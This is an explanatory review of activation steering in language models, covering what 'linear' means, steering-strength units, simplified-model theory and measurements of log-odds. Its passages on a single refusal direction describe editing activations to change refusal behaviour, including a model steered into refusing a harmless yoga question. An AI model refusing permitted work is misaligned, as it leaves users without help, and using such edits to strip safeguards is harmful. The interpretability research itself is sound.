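# How Far Activation Edits Stay Linear Before Model Behaviour Breaks Down

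## What an activation edit is and what "linear" can mean

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector to its internal state while it runs, without changing the model's weights or the user's prompt. A researcher finds a direction that corresponds to some concept, such as refusal or positive sentiment, multiplies it by a number, and adds the result partway through the computation. Small multipliers usually change the model's behaviour gradually. With large ones, the change can stall or reverse, and eventually the text becomes nonsense. People often call the range of gradual change "linear", but they use the word to mean several different things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

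### The edit

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta often used in steering research, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 entries.

Each layer computes something from the current activation and adds the result to it, so the activation behaves as a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. A layer makes two such additions, one from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a small feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides the results by their sum,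 which gives probabilities for the next token.

Since the stream is a sum, one more term is easy to slip in. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the edit as

h ← h + αv

where h is the activation, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way. Every later layer then computes from the altered sum.

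Refusal is one example. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They averaged each group's activations at a given layer and token position, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The resulting vector, called the difference of means, points from "harmless" towards "harmful". Its length is the distance between the two averages, so adding it once (α = 1) moves a harmless prompt's activation by that distance. The researchers added the vector at a single layer and at all token positions. Gemma 7B, a chat model from Google, normally lists three health benefits of yoga when asked. With the vector added, it declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The same method induced refusals of harmless requests across 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion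 parameters.

A single vector can work this well without capturing the whole concept. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) uses the same difference of means and the same added term, but computes a separate direction for each kind of request that a model should decline. Earlier work found a single direction for sentiment and showed by intervention that it affects the output. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether that direction captures all of sentiment.

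### Where the vector comes from and where it goes

The method took its present form in 2023. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a model's activations on the prompt "Hate" from those on "Love" and added the difference to its activations while it continued other text. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023; often cited as Rimsky et al., 2024) averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. Each pair is the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end, one matching the behaviour and the other its opposite.

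Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are another source of vectors. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers label a direction based on the texts that activate it. In the best-known example, turning up a direction labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet made the model write about the bridge, as recounted in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026).

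There are two ways to steer with such a feature. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) takes the feature's decoder direction (the vector that the SAE uses to write the feature back into the activation), rescales it to length one, and adds α times the result, which is the edit formula with a different v. The other way, "clamping", sets the feature's coefficient to a fixed value. If the text already activates the feature at 3 and the experimenter clamps it to 10, the edit raises the coefficient by only 7, whereas plain addition adds the same vector at every token regardless of how active the feature already is.

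The effect of an edit depends heavily on the layer. Panickssery and colleagues tested each layer of Llama 2 7B Chat with multipliers of −1 and 1 and found the largest effects at layer 13 and its neighbours. Turner and colleagues found that a vector about weddings in GPT-2-XL, an older 48-layer model, already had an effect at the first layer, peaked at layer 6 and declined after that.

Papers also differ in which tokens they edit. Turner and colleagues edit a subset of positions, Panickssery and colleagues edit every token after the user's prompt, and Arditi and colleagues edit all of them. *Compositional Literary Primitives* edits only the last token at each step of generation. A strength of 2 can therefore mean a very different amount of editing in one paper than in another, even when the vectors are equally long.

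### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual justification for activation edits is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. This wording made the hypothesis popular in 2022. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples can refute the strong version, but the weak version is hard to refute because a failure for one concept in one model doesn't rule out directions for other concepts or in other models.

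Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalise the idea in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, starting from three readings of it. On the subspace reading, pairs such as king/queen and man/woman all differ along one common direction. On the measurement reading, a linear probe (a weighted sum of an activation's entries) recovers how likely a concept is. On the intervention reading, adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing others.

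Their model covers only the last step of the computation. Write λ for the final activation of a context and γ(y) for the vector that the model stores for each output word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). Take the ratio for two words and the normalising total cancels:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The left side is the log-odds of "queen" against "king". The theorem about reading is that if the differences γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and so on all point the same way, the projection of λ onto their shared direction gives the log-odds for every such pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair.

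To change a concept, Park and colleagues define a second vector, λ̄, from pairs of contexts that differ only in that concept, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Adding c times λ̄ to λ raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by c × λ̄·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), which is linear in c. For a concept that can vary independently, such as French against English, the corresponding product is zero and the odds don't change. In Llama 2 7B, the pattern held on the prompt "Long live the". The most likely next word was "king" at strength 0, "Queen" at 0.1 and "queen" from 0.2 onwards. By 0.4, "king" had dropped out of the top five.

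This result establishes less about steering in general than its frequent citation might suggest. Part of the linearity does not depend on the hypothesis. At this last step, adding any vector changes the log-odds of any two words in a straight line, because softmax makes those log-odds a dot product. The hypothesis adds that one direction works for all the word pairs of a concept and leaves other pairs unchanged. Park and colleagues also say that they do not address intermediate layers, and Lee and colleagues object to papers that apply the theorems there anyway. Most steering happens in those layers, with many nonlinear operations still to come.

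The vector that reads a concept is also generally different from the one that changes it. Park and colleagues can convert one into the other only after choosing a particular way to measure angles between vectors, which they estimate from the spread of the model's word vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that any such conversion needs an extra assumption about geometry. If we re-express all activations in new coordinates, h′ = Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w must become A⁻ᵀw to give the same readings. On this view, the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and successfully reading a concept is not enough to determine which vector to add.

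### Four claims behind one word

When people call steering "linear", they may mean any of the following:

- **A concept is a direction.** Activations on texts with the concept differ from activations on texts without it along one line.
- **Later layers respond in proportion to a small edit.** Twice the edit produces twice the change downstream.
- **Log-odds rise in proportion to strength.** Each extra unit of α adds the same amount to the log-odds of the target outcome.
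- **Judged behaviour changes gradually.** A person or a grading model that rates the generated text sees the trait increase by degrees.

None of these implies the one after it. For example, layer 15 might store a concept along a clean direction, while a later unit responds only when the component along that direction passes a threshold. Small edits would then have no effect and a slightly larger one would have the full effect, even though the concept is a direction throughout. It's also possible that no later layer uses the direction. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) repeat an old warning that a model doesn't necessarily use a variable just because a probe can decode it.

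Any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough range, so a proportional response to *small* edits is a weak property. The slope at the starting point doesn't show how far the response stays linear, whereas the claim about log-odds covers a whole range of strengths. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models log-odds as roughly linear in steering strength at first and strongly nonlinear at greater strengths.

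Most confusion arises in the step from log-odds to behaviour. Suppose a model chooses between refusing and complying, the log-odds of refusal start at −3, and each unit of edit strength adds exactly 1. The probability of refusal is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

| Steering strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of refusal | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Probability of refusal | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

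The log-odds form a straight line and the probabilities form an S-curve. The first unit of strength adds about 7 percentage points to the probability, the third and fourth add 23 each, and the sixth adds 7 again. The way the model responds to the edit does not change, but a reader who saw only the bottom row might conclude that the edit had begun to fail around strength 5. Many published plots, including those of Panickssery and colleagues, show average probabilities. On that scale, an unbroken straight line in log-odds levels off near the top but does not turn back down.

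The starting point matters as much as the slope. With the same gain, two units of strength raise the probability of the behaviour from 5% to 27% if a prompt's log-odds start at −3, but from 50% to 88% if they start at 0. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises adding a fixed vector because the edit does not adjust for how much of the behaviour is already present, so α alone does not determine the outcome.

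Generated text adds further distortions. Arditi and colleagues had their models always pick the most likely token, and scored each answer 1 if it contained a stock refusal phrase and 0 otherwise. Under a rule like that, the model in the table never refuses below strength 3 and always refuses above it. But across a hundred prompts with starting log-odds spread between −5 and −1, the refusal rate would climb smoothly between strengths 1 and 5, even though each prompt flips abruptly.

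Long answers can do the reverse and turn a gradual change into a sharp one. If each token has a 0.1% chance of derailing the text, a 100-token answer goes wrong about 10% of the time. At 1% per token, it goes wrong 63% of the time, and at 3%, 95%. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate open-ended answers from 1 to 10, and they restricted their range of multipliers because larger ones degraded the writing.

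### Units of strength

A claim such as "steering works up to strength 8" means little without a unit. Some papers rescale v to length one, while others keep the length it had after the subtraction. In *Compositional Literary Primitives*, useful strengths ran from 8 to 14 in a Llama model and from 200 to 1,200 in a Gemma model. The paper attributes most of the gap to how the two SAEs scale their decoder directions.

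The activations that v is added to vary in length, even when v itself has a standard length. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured activation length (the square root of the sum of squared entries) at each layer. In GPT-2-XL it grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to nearly a factor of five. Most other models they tried also showed long stretches of exponential growth, though in some the length fell at certain depths. Each layer rescales its input to a standard length before working on it, so the effect of an edit depends on its size relative to the activation. In GPT-2-XL, a vector with 20% of the activation's length at layer 5 has about 4% of the activation's length at layer 41.

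Comparisons between models have the same problem. Wu and colleagues steered Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with raw vectors and a fixed raw coefficient, and the effect appeared to grow steadily with model size. But the raw vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size, so the relative strength of the edit differed between models. When they expressed strength as a fraction of activation length and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, they found no significant trend, although their interval does not rule out a moderate one. Changing the outcome measure, or how they chose the layer and strength, also removed the trend.

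Recent papers mostly use one of two relative scales. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the edit by each activation's own length, giving h + α‖h‖v̂, where v̂ is the vector at length one, so α = 0.1 means an edit one tenth as long as the activation. Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses a raw α for the edit and also reports η = |α|m/r, where m is the length to which Raj scales all vectors at a layer and r is the layer's average activation length. The two scales should usually agree closely, because activation lengths vary little within a layer. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured last-token activations in eight models and found that, from the fourth layer on, the standard deviation of lengths within a layer was at most 15% of the mean, and under 9% in its four main models. The first token of a text is an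 exception, and Heimersheim and Turner left it out of their averages because its length follows a different pattern.

A reasonable objection to measuring edits in activation lengths is that the unit is too large. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear-related steering in a model that handles images as well as text, reports activation lengths of roughly 244 to 391 and difference-of-means vectors of length 33 to 59. An edit of one full activation length would be about seven times any contrast in its data, far outside what the model normally encounters. On this argument, the natural unit is the gap between the two averages, which is what α = 1 means for Arditi and colleagues. The gap was about a seventh of activation length in *FearCaut-Qwen* and between an eighth and a quarter in the Qwen3 models, so an edit of half an activation length is two to four times as large as the average difference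 between texts with the concept and texts without it.

Relative units make doses comparable but not equally safe. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) steers with SAE features in a 2-billion-parameter model whose activation length rose from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24. The same grid of coefficients applied about 2.5 times the force at the later layer, and the text lost coherence. The paper attributes this to the extra force, but its description implies that the edits scaled with activation length. If so, the relative dose was the same at both layers, and a fraction that the model tolerates at layer 22 can be too much at layer 24.

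## Theory: what a simplified model predicts as strength rises

Adding a vector at the last step of a language model changes the log-odds between any two tokens linearly with the vector's strength. Probabilities must sum to one, so they can't all change linearly, and many reverse direction as strength rises. Taimeskhanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) proved the consequences in a simplified model, then tested them on eleven language models. They call this the first theoretical analysis of steering strength, although Wolf, Wies and colleagues had already proved related bounds from different assumptions in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024).

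### The simplified model

The simplified model gives each context, meaning the text so far, its own vector h, which training can place anywhere. A single matrix W turns h into a score for each token. The model leaves out the layers that would compute h, on the reasoning that a large network is flexible enough to put its activations almost wherever training pushes them.

A concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts. In the paper's example, nine tokens form three concepts: lowercase letters, uppercase letters and Greek letters. Each context, such as "aab", contains tokens from only one concept, but the next token can come from any concept. In the training data, each token has one probability after all contexts of its own concept and a single lower probability after all other contexts. For instance, the letter "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

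The theory also assumes perfect training, so the model reproduces the probabilities in its data exactly. This assumption is reasonable for data this simple, since a trained model reached a loss of 1.3318 against a theoretical minimum of 1.3317.

The steering vector is the usual difference of means, here between "positive" contexts, which belong to the target concept, and "negative" contexts, which don't.

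### One formula for every token

Because W is linear, adding αv to h raises the score of token z by α times a fixed number. Perfect training makes that number easy to find. Each score equals the logarithm of the token's probability in the data plus a constant that all tokens share, and softmax ignores shared constants. The number is therefore

M(z) = average of log p(z) over positive contexts − average of log p(z) over negative contexts

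and the steered probability is

p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M(z) the token's log-odds. It compares one token in two kinds of context, not two outcomes in one context, so "gain" is a less confusing name. A gain of 2 means that the token is about e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely after positive contexts as after negative ones. Under the assumptions above, every target token has a positive gain, and every other token has a gain of zero or less.

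A made-up vocabulary of three tokens can show most of the results. The first two tokens belong to the target concept, with base probabilities of 0.01 and 0.09 and gains of 3 and 2 per unit of strength. The third does not belong to it, and has a base probability of 0.90 and a gain of 0. At strength 1, the formula multiplies the base probabilities by e³, e² and 1, which gives 0.20, 0.67 and 0.90. Dividing each by their sum, 1.77, gives the second column of the table (some columns are off by 0.01 because of rounding).

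| Steering strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token (target, gain 3) | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Second token (target, gain 2) | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Third token (gain 0) | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| First two together | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

### Single tokens rise, peak and fall

The second token belongs to the target concept and its score rises at every step, yet its probability peaks and then drops. The reason is that tokens compete for a fixed total. The slope of a token's probability is

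p_α(z) × (M(z) − average gain)

where the average weights each token by its current probability. At strength 0 the average gain is only 0.21, so both target tokens rise. As they take over, the average rises with them. It reaches 2 at a strength of about 1.73, where the second token peaks at 0.52. Beyond that point the second token is a below-average competitor, and the first token takes its share.

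The general theorem follows the same logic. The average gain always increases with strength because its slope is the variance of the gains, which can't be negative. Each token's probability therefore has exactly one peak, except that tokens with the highest gain only rise and those with the lowest only fall. All tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than all tokens inside it. Some tokens outside the concept peak at a negative strength, so positive steering only lowers their probability.

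Tracking a single word can therefore be a misleading way to measure steering. If the probability of "happy" starts to fall as strength rises, it may have shifted to "ecstatic". The strength at which a word's probability peaks also depends on the context, so the same strength can be too low to reach the peak on one prompt and past it on another. Taimeskhanov and colleagues take this as a reason to adapt the strength to the prompt.

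### The target concept follows an S-curve

The total probability of all target tokens never falls as strength increases. In the example, it rises from 0.10 to 0.49, 0.91, 0.99 and 1.00. In the theorem, this total is a hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function, of a quantity that grows with strength.

The S-shape is a weaker finding than it sounds, because any probability is an S-shaped function of its own log-odds. How those log-odds change with strength is more informative. Their slope equals the average gain inside the concept minus the average gain outside it. For the target concept this difference is always positive, and it can't exceed the gap between the highest and lowest gains in the vocabulary. In the example, the slope starts at 2.1 and rises towards 3 as the first token comes to account for most of the concept's probability. A concept's log-odds are therefore only roughly linear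 in strength, even in a model where the log-odds between any two tokens are exactly linear.

The slope also never shrinks to zero, so the log-odds keep climbing even where the probability levels off. This model must therefore leave out whatever causes the strong nonlinearity in log-odds that *Why Steering Works* describes at greater strengths.

Experiments had suggested the S-shape before there was a proof. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 and Mistral models towards concepts such as humour and compliance, and fitted a hyperbolic tangent to the effect. Wolf and colleagues derived the same function as a lower bound. They assumed that, at the last layer, the edit separates the scores of good and bad answers by some margin. In Llama 2 13B, the measured curves had the predicted shape but were steeper than expected.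 Their fitted steepness was 0.5 to 3, whereas the researchers' estimate from the activations was 0.1 to 0.4. Steeper curves are consistent with a lower bound, but the researchers could not use the theory to work out in advance how strong an edit to use.

### Other concepts lose their probability

The formula and proof by Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that if a concept contains neither the highest-gain nor the lowest-gain token, its probability goes to zero at large strengths in both directions. They write instead that the probability returns to its unsteered value. In slides about the work, however, they describe the curve as a bump, which fits the formula.

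A small example with three concepts, each with one token, shows the difference. Each token is e³ ≈ 20 times as likely after its own concept's contexts as after the others. The steering vector targets the first concept, and its negative contexts come one third from the second concept and two thirds from the third. The gains are then 3, −1 and −2. On a prompt from the second concept, that concept's token starts at 91% probability and drops to 27% at strength 1 and 0.7% at strength 2. With negative steering, it falls to 50% at strength −3 and 12% at −5, because the third concept's token gains probability. It does not return to 91% at larger strengths in either direction.

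This result suggests one way that text becomes incoherent. The simplified model assigns every token to a concept, including words such as "the" and "of" and the words the user asked about. A strong enough edit removes all of these words from the output.

This result may seem to conflict with that of Park and colleagues, in which steering leaves unrelated concepts unchanged. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the difference to the papers' assumptions and to how they measure a concept. The choice of measure seems to explain much of the difference, because if a French word and its English counterpart have the same gain, the odds between them stay fixed in this model too, even while both lose probability to the target concept.

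### Prediction quality falls with the square of strength

Cross-entropy is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next in a text, so lower is better. Near zero strength, the theorem puts the increase at

½ × (variance of the gains) × α²

averaged over contexts. There is no term in α itself, so very small edits cost almost nothing. In the three-token example the variance is 0.41, which gives an increase of about 0.20α².

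| Steering strength | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase by the square law | 0.0020 | 0.051 | 0.20 | 3.2 |
| Exact increase | 0.0022 | 0.069 | 0.36 | 6.7 |

The square law is a good approximation at strength 0.1, but at 0.5 it underestimates the increase in cross-entropy by a quarter, even though the target concept has only reached 24%. In von Rütte and colleagues' data, the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as cross-entropy, followed α² for perplexities up to 2,000. The theorem does not predict that the quadratic relationship would hold over such a wide range.

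For a small edit, the benefit grows in proportion to strength while the harm to other abilities grows with the square of strength, so there should be a range in which steering changes the behaviour with little harm. Wolf and colleagues made this argument first. They measured harm using the probability of answering a question correctly, and assumed that an edit for one behaviour randomly shifts the scores of right and wrong answers to unrelated questions. In their tests on Llama 2 13B models, a coefficient of 2.5 was enough to flip the sign of each behaviour score, with a loss on multiple-choice questions that they judged tolerable.

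Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering "necessarily degrades global performance". This follows almost directly from their assumptions. A model that matches its data perfectly already has the lowest possible cross-entropy on that data, so no change to its predictions can lower it. The same would hold for steering with a random vector. The theorem adds the size of the increase in cross-entropy for small edits.

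Steering may still help on a particular task, because real models don't match their data perfectly and people often want something other than typical training text. When training is imperfect, the loss includes a term proportional to α. Its coefficient is the average gain under the model's predictions minus the average gain of the tokens that actually come next. If the model underrates the target tokens, this coefficient is negative, and a small edit towards them improves the predictions. *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, by Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, relies on this kind of improvement being available. Its method optimises the direction, calibrates when and how much to steer, and abstains when it finds no confident correction. The paper reports a provable improvement in performance. The argument that steering must do harm is therefore strongest for a fixed vector, applied everywhere, on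 text that the model already predicts well.

### Why normalisation makes the response level off

The simplified model leaves out normalisation, which rescales the input to each layer and to the final conversion into scores. This omission matters at large strengths. The version in Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Vu and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Angular Steering* that this puts activations on a sphere of fixed size, so adding a vector beforehand amounts to a rotation. The rotation is always less than 180°, however long the vector is.

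If the steering vector is at right angles to the activation, the tangent of the angle of rotation is the length of the edit divided by the length of the activation. An edit half as long as the activation turns it by 27°, one of equal length by 45°, and one three times as long by 72°. No edit in this direction can turn it past 90°.

The effect on log-odds is easiest to see when the edit comes just before the final normalisation, with no layers in between. Let A be the log-odds of one token against another without the edit, and B the log-odds that the model would compute from a steering vector of the same length alone. After a rotation by angle θ, the log-odds are

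A · cos θ + B · sin θ

The table shows this for A = −3 and B = 6.

| Edit length ÷ activation length | 0 | ½ | 1 | 3 | unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0° | 27° | 45° | 72° | 90° |
| Weight on the prompt (cos θ) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Weight on the vector (sin θ) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Log-odds | −3.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 6.0 |

Increasing the edit from zero to half the activation's length raises the log-odds by 3, and increasing it to the full length adds about 2 more. Going from one to three times that length adds only 2.6. In this example, the response is close to linear up to about half the activation's length, then grows more slowly.

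Normalisation can also make the log-odds fall slightly once the edit is strong enough. If the prompt already favours the outcome, with A = 3 and B = 4, the log-odds peak at 5 when the edit is a third longer than the activation. They then fall towards 4 as the edit grows, because normalisation shrinks the prompt's contribution.

An activation's length still has some influence despite the rescaling, because later layers add updates of limited size, and an update of a given size turns a long activation less than a short one. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds that at high steering strengths, letting activations grow modestly can cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 with little change in the steering effect. Its explanation is that when the steered concept takes up much of a fixed-length activation, less room is left for the rest of the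 context.

### At very large strength the prompt stops mattering

For a full transformer, Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the final activation as h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is everything that later layers add in response. Each of those layers works on a normalised input, so R(α) stays below a fixed size however large α becomes. As α grows, αv becomes much larger than both h and R(α). The final normalisation removes the activation's length, so the output scores approach those the model would compute from the steering vector v alone, whatever the prompt.

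If the edit continues at every generated token, the model then draws each new token from the same distribution, regardless of the preceding text. It will repeat a single token forever if it always picks the most likely one, or produce a string of unconnected words if it samples at random, and both are familiar forms of breakdown.

The two theories differ at this extreme. Without normalisation, the probability of the highest-gain token approaches 1 and cross-entropy keeps growing, by almost 2.8 per unit of strength in the three-token example. With normalisation, the scores settle at finite values, so several tokens can keep a share of the probability and cross-entropy levels off.

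Taimeskhanov and colleagues use this to recommend first finding the strength at which the output degenerates or stops depending on the prompt, then searching below it for the strongest concept effect that keeps cross-entropy within a set limit. This narrows the range of strengths to search, but a search is still needed.

### The tests on eleven models

The eleven models ranged from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, and included GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral models. The 12 concepts included joy, evil, lying, sycophancy, maths and coding. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts that expressed it. The negative texts either expressed the opposite or were written by the model under test from an empty prompt. The researchers averaged activations over each text, took the difference between the two sets' means, and in the main experiments added it at every position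 of the prompt.

For single tokens, the researchers plotted the eight most likely next tokens at strength 200 and traced each one's probability back to strength 0. As strength increased, most rose, peaked and fell, while a few rose throughout, as predicted. With vectors from middle and late layers, the top tokens fitted the concept, such as "terror" and "murderous" for evil, or "happiness" and "ecstatic" for joy, but with early layers they often didn't. Because the researchers chose only tokens that end up near the top, the plots can't confirm that nearly every token in the vocabulary has a single peak. The theory also predicts that tokens with extreme gains will come to dominate. This held for edits at the final layer, but generally not at intermediate layers.

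The test for whole concepts used 384 completions at each strength, 32 for each of 12 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B classified whether the concept was present in each. The curves were mostly S-shaped, though the appendix describes the prediction only as "more often true than false". Curves were cleaner for joy than for lying and cleaner for late layers than for early ones. Llama 2 was less consistent than other models.

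Some of the exceptions occurred because, at certain layers and strengths, the most likely next token was a dash or a full stop, so the output degenerated and the concept faded from it. This cannot happen in the simplified model, where the most likely token always belongs to the target concept.

Other exceptions come from how the judge model scored the text. Its instructions were to accept any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense. In Gemma 3 1B, the curve for evil rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. A stricter prompt with examples of what not to count removed much of this false rise. Three instruction-tuned judge models produced similar curves, while a small base model produced unreliable curves.

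Even the stricter prompt accepted repetitive wording, so a page of "murder murder murder" could count as a success. The S-curves therefore show that words related to the concept keep appearing as strength rises, but not that the text remains usable. The usable range could end well before the top of the curve.

Cross-entropy matched the predictions most closely. The researchers measured it on a million tokens of web text and found that it was U-shaped around zero steering strength and flat at large strengths. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell as they steered the model harder towards evil.

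Much of this testing probably used strengths far outside the normal steering range. Published plots run to strengths of 40 for concepts, 100 for cross-entropy and 200 for single tokens. If the vectors were about as long relative to the activations as those of Wu and colleagues, a strength of 40 would add a vector 5 to 10 times as long as the activation. This would turn the activation by roughly 80° if the two were at right angles. The tests are therefore better evidence about the overall shape of the curves than about where the linear range ends.

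### Which assumptions fail in real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to fixed sets of words. Lying, unlike joy, has no vocabulary of its own, since a lie can use the same words as a true statement. This may be why the curves for lying were less clean.

The linear decoder is a more serious simplification, because most edits happen many layers before the output. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested where it holds by applying the model's own final decoder to activations from earlier layers and checking whether the correct next token ranked first. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, this never worked at layers 0 to 15 for any of five kinds of factual and pattern questions, and it began to work between layers 18 and 24. A small nonlinear network could often recover the answers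 much earlier, so the information was present in a form that the decoder couldn't extract.

Steering followed the same pattern. Across 24 pairs of answer classes and five models, the test's highest accuracy at any layer predicted how far steering could raise the target token's probability, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. In one demonstration, Billa steered prompts whose answer was "London" towards "Paris", which worked at a late layer but had no effect at the middle layer. These results also suggest why strong edits at early layers favour unrelated tokens. At very large strength, the decoder is effectively applied to the steering vector itself, and it can't decode a vector from an early layer into meaningful tokens.

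However, a readable direction isn't always necessary. Refusal can be steered from middle layers, where later layers still have to turn the edit into words. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that refusal vectors act mainly through the content that later attention layers copy between tokens, and hardly at all through the attention pattern, which determines which tokens they copy from. Freezing that pattern reduced steering performance by only 8.83% across three model families. The simplified model omits all of these effects, which belong to the term R(α). With the pattern frozen, the copied content is a linear function of the normalised activations, which may help explain why a linear model still gets the general shape right.

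The simplified model also has a single vector per context, whereas a real edit can apply to one token or to all of them. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) shows that this choice greatly affects the strength at which text becomes corrupted. Its experiments on a Gemma model used a maximum strength of 50 when editing only the last prompt token, 5 when editing every prompt token, and 3 when editing every token in both prompt and answer. For a Llama model, the maximums were 80, 5 and 3. The theory can't account for differences this large because it has a single α and no term for the number of edited tokens.

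## Measurements of log-odds: a straight stretch, a bend and a flat end

In real models, the log-odds of a target answer at first rise almost in proportion to steering strength. The curve then bends, and at large strengths it levels off or falls. The simplified model explains the straight stretch but not the bend. The clearest evidence for both the straight stretch and the bend comes from experiments in which researchers prepare answers in advance and record the probability the steered model assigns to each, without having it generate any text.

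Earlier measurements relied on generated text. Von Rütte and colleagues had a second model classify what the steered model wrote, at 31 strengths and with edits in 8 to 32 layers at once. They also rescaled every edited activation to its original length. For compliance in Llama 2, the effect was linear while perplexity stayed below 100. Above that, the results became noisy, which they attributed to failures of the model or the classifier. A classifier can't reliably judge whether gibberish is compliant, so this method is least trustworthy where the effect might stop being linear. Using prepared answers avoids this problem because the text stays the same at every strength.

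### Preference and utility

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues give the model a prompt and two complete answers that differ in the target concept. If the prompt asks for a short restaurant review, one answer praises the food and the other complains about it. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens of the prepared answer in place. Call the two probabilities P₊ and P₋. The researchers define

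preference log-odds = log (P₊ / P₋)

utility log-odds = log [(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

Preference measures which of the two answers the model favours. Utility measures how likely the model is to give either of them, as a stand-in for its ability to do the task. Both formulas assume that P₊ is the probability of a valid answer times the probability of a positive leaning, and that the two factors are independent. The probability of a valid answer is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the ratio.

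Suppose P₊ is 0.30 and P₋ is 0.10 without steering. Preference is then log 3 = 1.1 and utility is log (0.4 / 0.6) = −0.4. If a strong edit lowers the probabilities to 0.06 and 0.005, preference rises to log 12 = 2.5 while utility drops to −2.7. Praise is now twelve times as likely as the other answer, but the model gives one of the two answers only 6.5% of the time. The preference score doesn't measure what the model writes the rest of the time.

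"Utility" is too broad a name for the second score, because a model gets no credit for an excellent review that differs from the one in the dataset. Strong steering towards praise might make an ecstatic review more likely than the dataset's polite one, and the score would fall even though the text is fine.

Another difficulty is that long answers have very low probabilities. If each token of a 30-token answer has a probability of 50%, the whole answer has a probability of about one in a billion. The researchers therefore allow an optional version that uses the average loss per token. In that version, the two numbers are no longer probabilities of competing outcomes, so they can add up to more than 1. When they do, the utility formula is undefined.

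### Three regions

The experiments used Gemma-2-9B-IT, edited at layer 20, and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, edited at layer 14. One dataset tests for psychopathic answers to personality questions, and another tests for power-seeking. The third takes ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. The researchers tried difference-of-means vectors, vectors trained with either of two objectives, and two kinds of fine-tuning. They multiplied each edit by a range of strengths.

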